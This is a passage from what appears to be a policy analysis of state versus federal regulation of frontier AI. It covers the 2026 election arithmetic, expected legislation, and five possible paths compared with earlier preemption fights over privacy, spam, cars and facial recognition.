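The table has five earlier cases and six features, so several explanations can fit the same results. All five cases are well known, which makes them unrepresentative. Such a list would miss state technology laws that Congress never noticed and bills that legislators dropped because they expected a federal override. Most of the cases also involve California, so they may reveal more about California than about states in general.

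Politics has also changed since these cases, most recently in the 2026 elections. The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote that Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, to pass in early 2027, and thinks President Trump might sign it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, instead sees the threat of a veto as an opening for lighter regulation. Several developments would help show which of the earlier paths frontier AI is following:

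- **Long deadlock, as with privacy.** More states copy the disclosure laws, companies keep complying with all of them, and federal bills stall over preemption again.
- **A quick ceiling, as with spam and food labels.** A large state sets a near date for a rule that limits research or sales, and developers unite behind a weaker federal bill. Support from California's own members of Congress would be an especially strong sign.
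- **A national standard with room for stricter states, as with cars.** Obernolte or other Republicans accept Trahan's revised preemption clause, and the White House signals that Trump would sign the bill.
- **Retreat by the states, as with some facial recognition bans.** Legislatures weaken their frontier laws before Congress acts, or governors keep vetoing anything stronger than disclosure.
- **A spreading ban on training.** Several states with large data centers or large markets adopt compatible limits, and developers change their training plans instead of moving the work or leaving those markets.
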